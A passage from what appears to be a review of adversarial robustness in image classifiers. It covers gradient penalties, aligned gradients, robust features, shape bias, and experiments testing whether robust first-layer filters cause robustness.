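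Recent work builds on this theory more than it tests it. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) cites the theory to justify using adversarially trained ImageNet networks when searching for realistic changes that would alter a classifier's decision. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) studies a different set, all the images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence, and relates its dimension to robust accuracy.

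### Penalising the gradient directly

If robust networks have small, smooth gradients, one can train for them without any attack. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, revived a method from 1992 called double backpropagation, which adds the squared length of the input gradient to the loss:

$$L(\theta,x,y) + \lambda\,\|\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\|_2^2$$

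The experiments used small convolutional networks with 32 first-layer filters, each 5 by 5, on MNIST, photographed house numbers and notMNIST. The resulting gradients looked smoother and made more sense as explanations. The networks resisted attacks designed for other networks but seemed vulnerable to attacks designed for these networks specifically, so the results were weak evidence of robustness.

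Ross and Doshi-Velez showed 11 people images of digits that an attack had altered until a network misclassified them. On MNIST, people agreed with the penalised network's wrong answer 16.4% of the time, compared with 2.0% for the standard network. On house numbers the difference was smaller, 46.3% against 40.0%. To fool the penalised network, the attack more often had to make the image look something like the wrong digit.

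Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues obtained much greater robustness by penalizing the L1 norm of the gradient. This is the same dual-norm penalty for l-infinity attacks, applied to the whole network instead of a single filter. With this penalty, they trained a Swin transformer only on unaltered ImageNet images, and it kept 51.6% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, compared with 56.1% for adversarial training and 0% for the standard network. Training with the penalty took about 60% as much computation as adversarial training.

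The penalised network's gradients were also as well aligned with image edges as those of the adversarially trained network. The penalty limits only the size of the gradient, so the alignment must have been a by-product, as the argument of Srinivas and colleagues predicts.

With the penalty, a ResNet-50 reached only 6.8% robust accuracy using ReLUs, but 30.0% using GELUs, a smooth alternative. For adversarial training, the choice made little difference (31.6% and 32.6%). With ReLUs, the input gradient jumps whenever a unit switches on or off, so gradient descent can't reliably reduce it. Most of the networks whose first-layer filters researchers have examined use ReLUs, so the transformer result may not carry over to them.

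### Training for aligned gradients

The evidence so far runs from robustness to readable gradients. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested the reverse direction. They added a term to the ordinary loss that rewards the gradient of each class score for pointing in a chosen direction:

$$L(\theta,x,y) + \lambda \sum_{c}\Bigl(1-\cos\bigl(\nabla_x f_c(x),\,t_c(x)\bigr)\Bigr)$$

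Here f_c is the score for class c, and moving the image x in the direction t_c(x) should make it look more like that class. The training used no perturbed images, and the cosine does not depend on the length of the gradient.

Ganz and colleagues chose the directions in four ways. In three, the direction points from the image towards an example of the class: one fixed image, the class average, or the most similar image in the class. The fourth uses a diffusion model, which estimates how to make a noisy image look more like a given class and how to make it look more like images in general. Subtracting the general direction from the class direction leaves what is specific to the class.

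They tested the networks with AutoAttack. The results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 are:

| Training | Clean accuracy | l2 attack, ε = 0.5 | l-infinity attack, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Aligned to one fixed image | 79.5% | 46.6% | 13.5% |
| Aligned to the class average | 81.4% | 47.3% | 11.2% |
| Aligned to the most similar image | 80.7% | 42.1% | 7.5% |
| Aligned to diffusion directions | 78.6% | 55.4% | 24.0% |
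| Adversarial, l2 | 86.8% | 60.8% | 19.6% |
| Adversarial, l-infinity | 82.5% | 56.6% | 37.6% |

The gains are real, because AutoAttack includes a gradient-free attack that hiding the gradients would not stop. They are much larger for l2 than for l-infinity. Ganz and colleagues suspect this is because the cosine is a Euclidean measure. Increasing λ made the gradients more readable and the network more robust.

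On STL, which has only 5,000 training images, the diffusion directions gave 43.5% accuracy under l-infinity attacks at 4/255, compared with 28.3% for adversarial training. On harder datasets, accuracy under l-infinity attacks was only 8.2% (CIFAR-100) and 5.5% (Tiny ImageNet). Adding the alignment term to TRADES training raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 43.5% to 45.8%.

So training for aligned gradients does make a network more robust, but it is less clear that this is because the gradients are meaningful to people. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a Swin transformer to align its class gradients with a map of the edges in the image, which is the same for every class. Robust accuracy on ImageNet still rose from 0% to 35.0% at 4/255. A large part of the benefit apparently comes from concentrating the gradient on edges, whether or not it depicts a class.

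This network's class gradients also aligned slightly better with edges than the adversarially trained network's did (a correlation of 0.61 versus 0.56), but this network's robust accuracy was 21 points lower. Alignment by this measure is therefore a poor guide to a network's robustness.

### What a readable gradient may not show

A gradient can look sensible without showing what the network uses. In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) tested whether the pixels with the largest gradients carry the most information about the label. They kept only those pixels in every image, blanked the rest and trained a new network on the masked images. They then did the same with the pixels with the smallest gradients and compared the accuracies.

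For standard ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the lowest-ranked pixels were more useful whenever the new network saw less than 40% of the image. For networks robust to l2 or l-infinity attacks, the highest-ranked pixels were more useful, and the advantage grew with ε. Readable gradients passed this test reasonably well, so the objection applies mainly to standard networks.

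Retraining shows what a new network can learn from the pixels, which may differ from what the original network used. Shah and colleagues therefore built a dataset in which the informative part of each image is known. Each image has a handwritten 0 or 1 in one half, chosen at random, and a meaningless square patch of lines in the other. Standard networks classified these images almost perfectly, and blanking the patch almost never changed their predictions. Their gradients still highlighted both the patch and the digit, while those of l2-robust networks highlighted only the digit.

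When the digit was always in the top half, the standard networks' gradients did not highlight the patch either. Shah and colleagues conclude that a standard network's gradient marks places where useful features occur in other images, and they prove that this can happen in a simplified model. First-layer filters could not prevent this, because the patch consists of lines, which activate edge filters much as a digit's strokes do. Only the deeper layers can distinguish the two.

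Another objection is specific to gradients of class scores, which can be changed arbitrarily without changing any prediction. A classifier's probabilities depend only on the differences between its scores, so adding the same function of the image to every score changes the gradients but not the probabilities. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites this weakness as a reason to steer a generative model with a robust classifier, arguing that adversarial training depends on the gradients and so protects them from manipulation. This is true of the gradient of the loss, where the added function cancels. But the function also cancels in the attacks used for training, so a robust classifier's score gradients are as easy to alter as any other classifier's.

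The results suggest that the network did more than use the same trick to satisfy the edge-alignment training. In principle, the trick could have been enough, since every class had the same target. But it would have left the loss gradient unchanged, and the correlation between that gradient and the image edges rose from −0.44 to +0.39.

### Filters and gradients in the same network

No published study appears to measure both the first-layer filters and the perceptual alignment of the gradients in the same convolutional networks. Ganz et al. and Srinivas et al. trained suitable ResNets but analysed only the gradients and the networks' behaviour. Their networks would be particularly useful because some became robust without adversarial examples. If the filters in those networks look like the filters in adversarially trained ones, the filters' appearance does not depend on the attack itself.

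A linear classifier has one filter, which covers the whole image and equals the input gradient up to scale, so the two don't need to be measured separately. Tsipras and colleagues trained such classifiers on MNIST. The standard one gave weight even to pixels that were only weakly correlated with the label. The robust one gave no weight to pixels below a certain level of correlation, so its input gradient was also zero at those pixels.

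The four-filter CIFAR-10 network that collapsed during one-step training is the nearest convolutional example. Removing its Laplace-like filter made its gradients on clean and noisy images agree again. This doesn't show that people can read those gradients, since they could agree perfectly and still look like noise to a person.

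## What the filters show about robust features

A common explanation of adversarial training is that it makes a network rely on robust features. A feature in this sense is a property of images that may predict their label, whether or not any network uses it. The clean first-layer filters of robust networks can look like pictures of these features, but a filter is part of one network. For example, a stripe filter shows that a network can detect stripes, but the images and their labels determine whether stripes predict the label "tiger" and still do so after an attack.

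### Useful and robustly useful features

The usual definitions come from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. A feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled so that its mean over the data is 0 and its variance is 1. With two classes, labelled −1 and +1, a feature is ρ-useful if it meets the first condition below for some ρ above zero, and γ-robustly useful if it meets the second for some γ above zero:

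$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y f(x)\,] \ge \rho \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\min_{\delta\in\Delta} y f(x+\delta)\Bigr] \ge \gamma$$

A useful, non-robust feature predicts the label on unaltered images, but an attacker can use perturbations from the allowed set Δ to make it point to the wrong class on average.

A filter's output at one position is also a function of the image, so it counts as a feature, though usually a weak one. Ilyas and colleagues worked instead with the outputs of the last layer before the class scores.

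For a feature that is a weighted sum of pixels with weights a, Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, separates the effect of the attack:

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y f(x+\delta)\Bigr] = \mathbb{E}\,[\,y f(x)\,] - \varepsilon\,\frac{\|a\|_*}{s}$$

Here s is the standard deviation of the weighted sum across images, and ‖a‖* is the dual norm that limits how far an attack can move a filter's output. Because the correlation with the label can't exceed 1, a feature can be robustly useful only if it varies between images by more than an attack can shift it.

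Goh applied this to CIFAR-10 images of trucks and frogs, using the patterns along which the images vary most. Under l2 attacks, the finer patterns were both less useful and less robust, and no single pattern was clearly useful but non-robust. Goh could build such a feature either by adding up many weak, fragile patterns or by mixing a robust, useful pattern with a fragile, useless one.

The second method describes an edge filter covered in speckle. Similarly, *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that non-robust features in standard networks respond to small patterns entangled with larger, more readable ones. Feature purification would make such a filter more robust without the network losing any useful property of the data. The difference between a speckled filter and a clean one therefore doesn't show that images contain useful non-robust features, and testing whether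 they do requires changing the images.

### Training on rebuilt images

Ilyas and colleagues tried to build a version of CIFAR-10 in which only robust features predict the label. They used a ResNet-50 adversarially trained against l2 attacks with ε = 0.5. For each training image, they picked another image at random and adjusted its pixels with 1,000 steps of gradient descent to make the robust network's last-layer outputs nearly match those for the original. They then gave the adjusted image the original's label. Patterns that the robust network used therefore still predicted the label, while anything left over from the starting image did not.

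They then trained a new network on the rebuilt images in the ordinary way and tested it on the real test set:

| Training | Clean accuracy | l2 attack, ε = 0.25 | l2 attack, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Standard, images rebuilt from the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Standard, images rebuilt from a standard network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

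Changing only the images made an ordinarily trained network somewhat robust. Other architectures gave the same results, so the rebuilt images were not just encoding the first network's weights. But at ε = 0.5, the new network had less than a third of the robust accuracy of the network used to rebuild its images. A useful follow-up study would examine the new network's first-layer filters. If they looked like those of adversarially trained networks, the data alone would be enough to produce that appearance.

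A second experiment tested whether non-robust features are useful by themselves. Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each image slightly until a standard network assigned it to a chosen wrong class, then labeled it as that class. To a person, the labels look wrong. Guessing would give 10% accuracy on the real test set, but a new network trained on these images reached 63.3% when the wrong class was random and 43.7% when all images from the same class received the same wrong label.

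Robust features explain part of the random-label result. In *Robust Feature Leakage* (2019), Goh trained a linear classifier on the randomly labelled images using only ten robust features, and it reached 23.5% accuracy. With fixed wrong labels, the same features gave 6.8%, which is worse than guessing, so the fixed-label result is the stronger evidence. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues argue that this result also can't come from useful patterns contaminated with useless ones, because the attack would reverse only the useless part of such a feature and the new network would learn to connect the useful part with the wrong class.

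Not all adversarial examples work this way. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, designed perturbations to fool one ResNet-18 but not ten others trained on the same data. Under an l-infinity bound, these perturbations fooled the target network 98.6% of the time and a newly trained one 0.8% of the time, whereas ordinary PGD perturbations transferred 52.1% of the time. When Nakkiran repeated the fixed-label experiment with the special perturbations, accuracy on the real labels was 2.5%, so these perturbations contained almost nothing useful to learn.

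Nakkiran also built a dataset with no fragile features. Each image is entirely black or entirely white, apart from slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. Average brightness separates the classes under l-infinity attacks of up to 0.9. Yet when a ResNet-18 was trained until it had memorised the wrong labels, a perturbation of 0.01 changed its prediction on almost every test image. The network was robust if training stopped after one pass through the data.

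Engstrom and colleagues accept both results and reply that they never claimed non-robust features cause every adversarial example. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) keeps the distinction and uses "adversarial bugs" for examples that exploit the blind spots of one set of weights.

In a later challenge, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), Li, Wang and colleagues argued that a truly useful feature should help under several kinds of training, not just classification with labels. They used three further methods to train networks on images rebuilt from robust and standard networks: matching altered copies of an image, filling in hidden patches, and removing noise. For each method, they divided the accuracy by what the same method reached with the original images. The lowest ratio on CIFAR-10 was 0.79 for robust features and 0.31 for non-robust ones.

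This test is stricter than the original definition, which requires only that a feature predict the label. Non-robust features still meet that definition, but they seem to be shortcuts for one kind of training.

Li and colleagues also found that the rebuilt images gave little robustness against l-infinity attacks. With ordinary supervised training, accuracy at 4/255 was 14.35% under PGD and 12.37% under AutoAttack. In a comparison of all four kinds of training, the lowest accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.23%. They question whether robust features exist in real datasets.

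That claim is too strong if "robust feature" has its original meaning. If a network classifies 71% of images correctly under attack in a two-class task, its answer is itself a robustly useful feature, with γ of about 0.71 − 0.29 = 0.42. The results do show that rebuilding images is an unreliable way to pass such features to another network.

### Shape, texture and the deeper layers

The first-layer filters do not show the largest changes that adversarial training makes to what a network detects. Chen and colleagues tested their l2-trained ImageNet networks and standard networks on images whose shape and texture conflict, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. Of the images that a network assigned to either the shape's class or the texture's class, the robust networks classified 67% by shape on average, and the standard networks 25%. The result was similar for AlexNet, GoogLeNet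 and ResNet-50.

Cutting images into patches and shuffling them destroys shape but keeps most texture. It lowered the robust ResNet-50's accuracy to 34%, compared with 58% for the standard one. On silhouettes, which have no texture, the robust network had 22% accuracy and the standard one 4%. (Both comparisons use only images that both networks had classified correctly when unaltered.)

Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, found a similar preference for shape after l-infinity training. They repainted test images in the style of paintings, which changes the texture but keeps the outlines. They then tested each ResNet-18 network on repainted versions of the images it had originally classified correctly. The last column gives accuracy on ordinary images under PGD attack.

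| Training | Caltech-256, repainted | Tiny ImageNet, repainted | Tiny ImageNet, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 16.8% | 7.3% | 0.01% |
| Standard, underfitted | 9.8% | 7.2% | 0.01% |
| l-infinity, ε = 8/255 | 19.8% | 18.8% | 14.25% |
| l-infinity, ε = 1/255 | 22.1% | 18.3% | 0.18% |
| One-step, ε = 4/255 | 22.0% | 20.2% | 0.13% |

The underfitted network had about the same clean accuracy as some of the robust ones, so lower clean accuracy doesn't explain the difference. The preference for shape doesn't make a network robust, since two networks on Tiny ImageNet with almost no resistance to PGD recognised repainted images about as well as the most robust network in the table.

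Chen and colleagues found that robust networks, although they favour shape, have fewer channels that detect whole objects than standard networks do. They used Network Dissection, which compares where a channel is active with regions that people have outlined and labelled, and names the channel after the best match among about 1,400 concepts. The robust GoogLeNet had 102% more colour detectors and 34% more texture detectors than the standard one, but 20% fewer object detectors and 26% fewer detectors of object parts. The robust AlexNet had 30 fewer dog detectors and 40 more sky detectors than its standard counterpart. The increases in colour and texture detectors were often larger in the higher layers.

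The labels partly explain the apparent contradiction. Chen and colleagues switched off one channel at a time and counted how many shape-based and texture-based answers changed. In the standard AlexNet, the channels labelled as texture detectors mattered nearly twice as much for texture as for shape. In the robust AlexNet, channels with that label mattered about equally for both, so "texture detector" describes them poorly. Naming a first-layer filter after the pattern it resembles calls for the same caution.

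These changes don't require attacks in training. A ResNet-50 trained only on repainted images classified images by shape 81% of the time. It also had more colour and texture detectors and fewer object detectors than the standard network.

Deep units are also easier to visualise in robust networks. The usual method follows the input gradient, as in image synthesis with a robust classifier, but maximises one unit's activation instead of raising a class score. With standard networks, the result often looks meaningless without added constraints that favour natural-looking images. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) got recognisable patterns from the last layer of an l2-trained ResNet-50 without such constraints. This fits with the network's perceptually aligned gradients.

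They also adjusted one image until its last-layer outputs matched those of another. For the robust network, the result looked like the second image, even for classes absent from training. For the standard network, it often still looked like the first.

### Are robust features human features?

These results suggest that robust networks process images more as people do. Engstrom and colleagues expect this because, as Tsipras and colleagues also argued, adversarial training makes a network insensitive to small changes that people ignore too. But human vision also ignores many other changes, and researchers choose the norm and ε.

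Under Goh's formula, whether a feature is robust depends heavily on the norm of the attack. Suppose the brightness of a pixel has a standard deviation of 0.25 across images. An l-infinity attack with ε = 8/255 lowers the pixel's robust usefulness by 0.13, so the pixel is a robust feature if its correlation with the label is higher than that. An l2 attack with ε = 0.5 lowers it by 2, and a correlation can't exceed 1. The same pixel can therefore be a robust feature under the first attack but not under the second, even though human vision is the same in both cases. The single-weight filters that appeared on MNIST only after l-infinity training are consistent with this, and they don't resemble the strokes people use to describe digits.

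The budget matters as well. Ilyas and colleagues analysed two classes whose images follow bell-shaped distributions with opposite means and the same covariance Σ, which describes how much the data vary in each direction. A standard classifier gives most weight to directions in which the classes differ and the data vary little. l2 adversarial training learns the correct means but replaces Σ with

$$\Sigma_r = \tfrac12\Sigma + \tfrac1\lambda I + \sqrt{\tfrac1\lambda\Sigma + \tfrac14\Sigma^2}$$

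where I is the identity matrix and 1/λ generally grows with ε. Take two directions with equal differences between the class means and variances of 1 and 0.01. The standard classifier weights the second direction 100 times as heavily as the first. With 1/λ = 0.1, the robust classifier weights it only about 9 times as heavily. The learned features are therefore a compromise between the structure of the data and the attacker's norm, and a larger ε moves the compromise towards the norm.

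A more direct test is to ask people what they see in images that a network treats as the same. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made such images, which they call model metamers, by adjusting white noise until a network's activations at one chosen stage matched those for a natural image. The network also had to assign both images to the same class. People then sorted the metamers into 16 categories.

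For standard networks, people found metamers from later stages harder to recognise, and by the last stages they were close to guessing. Many of these images looked like noise. Some changes to training or architecture made metamers easier to recognise, but late-stage metamers remained much harder than natural images in every network tested. A network's resistance to attacks did not fully predict how recognisable its metamers were. People tended to recognise the metamers that other networks could recognise, which suggests that each network ignores some differences that neither people nor other networks ignore.

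This limits what we can conclude from the matched images of Engstrom and colleagues. The images from their robust network resemble the targets, but resemblance in selected examples is weaker evidence than recognition tests with people. Robust features can be closer to human features than standard ones are and still differ greatly from them.

Metamers also help locate where in the network the difference arises. Those from early stages usually look much like the original image because early layers discard little information. Later stages can't recover what an earlier one discards, so the set of images that produce the same response can only stay the same or grow with depth. A network can therefore have readable first-layer filters and still give the same last-layer response to a photo of a dog and an image that looks like noise.

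### What a clean first layer says about the rest of the network

If no first-layer filter responds to a certain spatial frequency or colour difference, the network can't be using it. A filter that does respond to a feature, such as an edge, shows that the information is available, but not that the network's answer depends on it.

It would be over-reading to conclude from the first layer that the network is robust. In their reply to the comments on non-robust features, Engstrom and colleagues measured how far a small perturbation can move a layer's output, relative to the typical distance between its outputs for two different images:

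$$R(f) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max_{x'} \|f(x')-f(x)\|_2\bigr]}{\mathbb{E}\,\|f(x_1)-f(x_2)\|_2}$$

Here f is the layer's output and x′ is any image within a small distance of x. The first few layers of standard AlexNet and VGG16 networks were almost as stable as those of an adversarially trained ResNet-50, but the later layers were not. Neither network is much more robust than a standard ResNet. Chen and colleagues found noisy filters in a standard AlexNet, so how speckled a layer's filters look may not indicate how easily an attacker can disturb its output.

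A clean first layer also doesn't mean that the network represents fewer features. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) found that adversarial training reduces superposition in toy networks by making them drop the non-robust features described by Ilyas and colleagues. But *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) estimated the number of features in networks trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, including convolutional ones, and found that as capacity increased, the effect of adversarial training shifted from reducing the number of features towards increasing it.

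Even when the representation becomes simpler, the mechanism may not. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, tested this by continuing to train the language model GPT-2 Small with and without l2 attacks on the numbers that represent each word. Both versions were almost perfect at identifying which of two people named in a sentence is the indirect object. The robust version had 26% fewer sparse-autoencoder features active at the relevant words.

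Elimadi then looked for the circuit, the set of internal connections needed to reproduce the behaviour. Recovering 70% of the effect took 512 connections in the standard model and 1,000 in the robust one. Recovering 85% took 1,000 in both, and recovering 95% took 16,000 in the standard model and 2,000 in the robust one. Adversarial training therefore made the circuit much smaller only at the 95% level. Nobody could have predicted this from the number of active features alone, and a picture of a network's first-layer filters contains less information about its later computation than that number does.

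## Whether changing the first layer changes robustness

Pictures and measurements can show that certain filters accompany robustness, but testing whether they cause it requires changing a network's first layer and measuring robust accuracy again. Several groups have done this, and their conclusions look contradictory, partly because they tested different claims.

### Three claims and their tests

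Robust-looking first-layer filters are sufficient for robustness if every network that has them is robust, however its other layers were trained. To test this, researchers can freeze such filters, train the later layers on unaltered images, and attack the resulting network.

The filters are necessary if no network can be robust without them. To test this, one can fix standard or random filters in the first layer and train the rest of the network adversarially. If robust accuracy is as high as usual, the filters aren't necessary.

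The filters contribute to robustness if replacing them lowers robust accuracy in at least some networks. This is the weakest claim and the hardest to test fairly, because the later layers were trained on the original filters' outputs, and any replacement disrupts those layers. A fair test needs a control network that goes through the same replacement and retraining but ends up with robust filters again.

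First-layer filters can contribute to a network's robustness without being necessary for it. One network may depend heavily on its first layer, while another, whose later layers were trained to work with different filters, is just as robust.

### Smoothing filters by hand

The simplest intervention edits the filters of a finished network and retrains nothing. *High Frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks* does this by adding to each first-layer weight a share ρ of its eight neighbours:

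$$w'_{i,j} = w_{i,j} + \rho \sum_{(h,k)\in N(i,j)} w_{h,k}$$

Copies of the outermost weights replace the missing neighbours at the border. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 without an attack and under l-infinity PGD. An ε of 0.03 is about 8/255.

| Network | Clean | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.06 | ε = 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 85.6% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Standard, ρ = 0.25 | 74.3% | 2.1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
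| Standard, ρ = 1 | 63.1% | 8.6% | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| Adversarially trained | 70.7% | 40.3% | 13.8% | 3.8% |
| Adversarially trained, ρ = 0.25 | 66.7% | 35.2% | 11.6% | 4.0% |
| Adversarially trained, ρ = 1 | 63.8% | 33.7% | 17.5% | 13.1% |

Smoothing raises the standard network's robust accuracy, but not to the 10% that a classifier giving every image the same label would score under any attack. It also lowers clean accuracy by 22 points. The paper points out that the smoothed network beats the adversarially trained one at ε = 0.09, but both score below 10% there.

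In the adversarially trained network, smoothing lowers robust accuracy at the bound used in training and raises it only at larger bounds. The paper concludes that robust networks tend to have smooth filters but that "the reverse is not always true".

The method is also a crude test of smoothness, because it changes the size of the weights as well as their smoothness. At ρ = 1, a filter with nine equal weights grows ninefold, and a vertical edge filter keeps its pattern but grows sixfold. The later layers then receive much larger inputs than in training, which could explain part of the lost accuracy.

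Full smoothing also turns both a single central weight and a 3 by 3 checkerboard into nine equal weights. It would destroy the single-position filters that Gavrikov and Keuper found in almost all robust CIFAR-10 networks. A better test would rescale each smoothed filter to its usual output magnitude and then let the later layers adapt.

### Ordinary layers on top of robust ones

One can directly test whether adversarially trained early layers are enough for robustness by taking them from a trained network and training new layers on top of them in the ordinary way. Allen-Zhu and Li did this in their purification experiments and got 0% robust accuracy, but they used an l2 attack, so we can't conclude anything certain about l-infinity robustness from this result alone.

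In *Early Layers Are More Important For Adversarial Robustness*, Bakiskan, Cekic and Madhow (2022) ran the l-infinity version of the experiment, again on CIFAR-10, at every possible split point in a ResNet and a VGG network. They trained a whole network, froze the layers before the split, reset the rest to random weights and trained those again. They used PGD at 8/255 for training and testing, with 100 steps in the tests.

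The ResNet had 93.9% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy when only its first convolution was taken from the robust network. VGG also had 0.00% robust accuracy. Robust first-layer filters are therefore not sufficient for robustness in these networks.

A likely reason is that later layers can rebuild what the first layer appears to have removed. Suppose the robust first layer has a single-weight filter that copies each pixel above some threshold. A 3 by 3 filter in the second layer can then weight nine neighbouring copies in any pattern, including a checkerboard. Ordinary training rewards such patterns whenever they help predict the label.

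Handwritten digits are a partial exception. Fixed thresholding channels and binarised inputs both made MNIST networks more robust without adversarial training, although the hand-built copy of a robust network failed completely.

High-quality filters throughout the network aren't enough to make it robust either. Gavrikov and Keuper point out that standard ImageNet networks score high on their measures of filter quality, such as how varied the filters are and how few are nearly zero, but are not robust.

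### Why early layers still get the credit

Despite the 0.00% result, Bakiskan and colleagues conclude, as in their title, that early layers matter more than late ones. One of their arguments uses loss, which can distinguish a network that is narrowly wrong from one that is very confidently wrong even when both have robust accuracy near zero.

Freezing the ResNet's robust first convolution and the next four lowered the loss under attack from 44.2 to 19.8, but robust accuracy was only 1.4%. Across all the split points, the loss fell roughly exponentially as the robust part grew, so most of the drop came from the early layers.

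This evidence points to the early layers as a group more than to the first layer. With only the first convolution frozen, the ResNet's loss was 38.0, compared with 37.9 when that convolution came from a standard network. In VGG it was 57.7 compared with 61.2. A loss of 19.8 is also still very high, since guessing all ten classes with equal probability gives 2.3.

Another argument follows the perturbation through the network. For layer l, Bakiskan and colleagues divide the size of the change in the layer's output by the size of the output itself:

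$$\mathrm{PSR}_l = \frac{\|f_l(x) - f_l(x+e)\|_p}{\|f_l(x)\|_p}$$

Here f_l(x) is the output for image x, and e is the perturbation. The gap between the standard and robust networks widened quickly in the early layers and more slowly after that. Perturbations that the early layers don't limit apparently grow too large for later layers to handle.

Siddiqui and Breuel (2021), in *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, make the stronger claim that retraining only the early layers is both necessary and sufficient for robustness. Their evidence comes from splitting ResNet and VGG networks into six modules and retraining some while freezing the others. This seems to contradict Allen-Zhu and Li directly, but the two experiments differ in which part of the network is trained last.

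Allen-Zhu and Li froze robust early layers and then trained the later layers without attacks. Siddiqui and Breuel froze ordinary later layers and then trained the early layers with attacks on the whole network. Bakiskan and colleagues tried both orders with the same ResNet, and the robust accuracies were very different:

| Early part of the network | Robust early part frozen, rest then trained ordinarily | Ordinary later part frozen, early part then trained adversarially |
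|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| Through stage 1 (5 convolutions) | 1.4% | 13.6% |
| Through stage 2 | 12.5% | 29.8% |
| Through stage 3 | 29.3% | 45.8% |
| Everything except the output layer | 45.1% | 49.1% |

If the later layers are already fixed, adversarial training can shape the early layers so that an attack no longer triggers the fragile patterns the later layers respond to. But nothing in ordinary training stops later layers from learning new fragile patterns on top of fixed early layers. "Sufficient" in Siddiqui and Breuel's sense therefore means that training the early layers against attacks can protect a given set of later layers, not that robust early layers protect any layers that follow them.

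The first convolution has little effect on robustness in either order. Training it alone against attacks reached 0.5% robust accuracy and cut clean accuracy from 94.5% to 48.8%. The 13.6% robust accuracy for stage 1 is also unimpressive, because that network had only 17.0% clean accuracy.

The studies still differ on how many layers matter. In Siddiqui and Breuel's layer-by-layer test of a ResNet-18, the gains levelled off after the first seven layers, but in the table they continue through stage 3. Siddiqui and Breuel mixed clean images into half of each training batch and used a different optimiser, which may explain part of the difference. The largest single gain came from the first layer, but they describe the effect as accumulating over layers, with no layer contributing a great deal by itself. On ImageNet, the middle modules also mattered.

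Allen-Zhu and Li's result is also hard to reconcile with the lower rows of the table. They applied their procedure at nine depths, from the 9th to the 29th of 31 convolutional layers, and report 0% without giving separate results for each depth. Bakiskan and colleagues' ResNet kept 29.3% when three of its four stages were robust. The l2 attack may explain the difference, but no study has run both attacks on the same frozen layers.

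Results from two other methods also suggest that early layers matter for robustness. *Training Robust Deep Neural Networks via Adversarial Noise Propagation* (2019) adds adversarial noise to the hidden layers of a VGG-16 during training. Robustness improved as the noise was extended through the first few layers, but did not improve steadily when it was extended further. *DeepProv* (2025) repairs trained networks one layer at a time and finds that repairs to early layers help most. Its largest gain, 77 points of accuracy under attack, came from repairing the first layer of Ember-DNN, a network that doesn't process images and so has no filters of the kind discussed here.

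### How much a robust network depends on its first layer

Bakiskan and colleagues also tested single layers by resetting one layer of a fully robust network and retraining only that layer on unaltered images. When they did this to the ResNet's first convolution, robust accuracy fell to 14.1%, compared with 48.1% in the control, where they retrained the same layer adversarially. The robust first layer therefore contributes a great deal to this network's robustness.

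However, other layers contribute about as much. Retraining the ResNet's second convolution in the same way left 16.0%, and retraining the third left 13.4%. In VGG, retraining the first convolution left 11.6%, and retraining the second left only 2.1%. Retraining the ResNet's last convolution had a much smaller effect, leaving 39.2%.

The scales and shifts of the first batch normalisation layer help to set the threshold of the ReLU that follows. Retraining only this layer on unaltered images lowered robust accuracy to 34.9% in the ResNet, a loss of 13 points, and to 30.0% in VGG, even though the first-layer filters did not change. A picture of the filters therefore doesn't show everything the first layer contributes, because it leaves out these scales and thresholds.

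Zeise and Vlaar, in *BatchNorm Layers have an Outsized Effect on Adversarial Robustness*, use partial adversarial training to study these normalisation layers specifically.

### Adversarial training on top of standard filters

To test whether robust early layers are necessary for robustness, Bakiskan and colleagues did the reverse of the frozen-layer experiment. They froze the early layers of a standard network and trained the rest adversarially. In their controls, the frozen layers came from a robust network. The table gives robust accuracy, with the control in brackets.

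| Frozen layers | ResNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 47.6% (48.4%) | 41.9% (42.4%) |
| First convolution and its normalisation | 47.1% (47.9%) | 41.9% (42.7%) |
| First two convolutions | 46.7% (48.0%) | 36.6% (42.4%) |
| First three convolutions | 46.9% (48.0%) | 30.4% (42.2%) |
| First four convolutions | 44.7% (48.2%) | did not learn (42.2%) |

A network with standard first-layer filters can thus be almost exactly as robust as one with robust filters. The differences of under one point in the first two rows are probably too small to interpret, since each experiment was run only once. Elsewhere in the study, two near-identical retrainings of the ResNet's first convolution differed by 1.3 points (46.8% and 48.1%).

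This is the strongest evidence that the appearance of first-layer filters does not make a network robust. In the first row, clean accuracy was also nearly unchanged, at 84.4% compared with 84.3% in the control, so the network did not keep its robustness by giving up accuracy.

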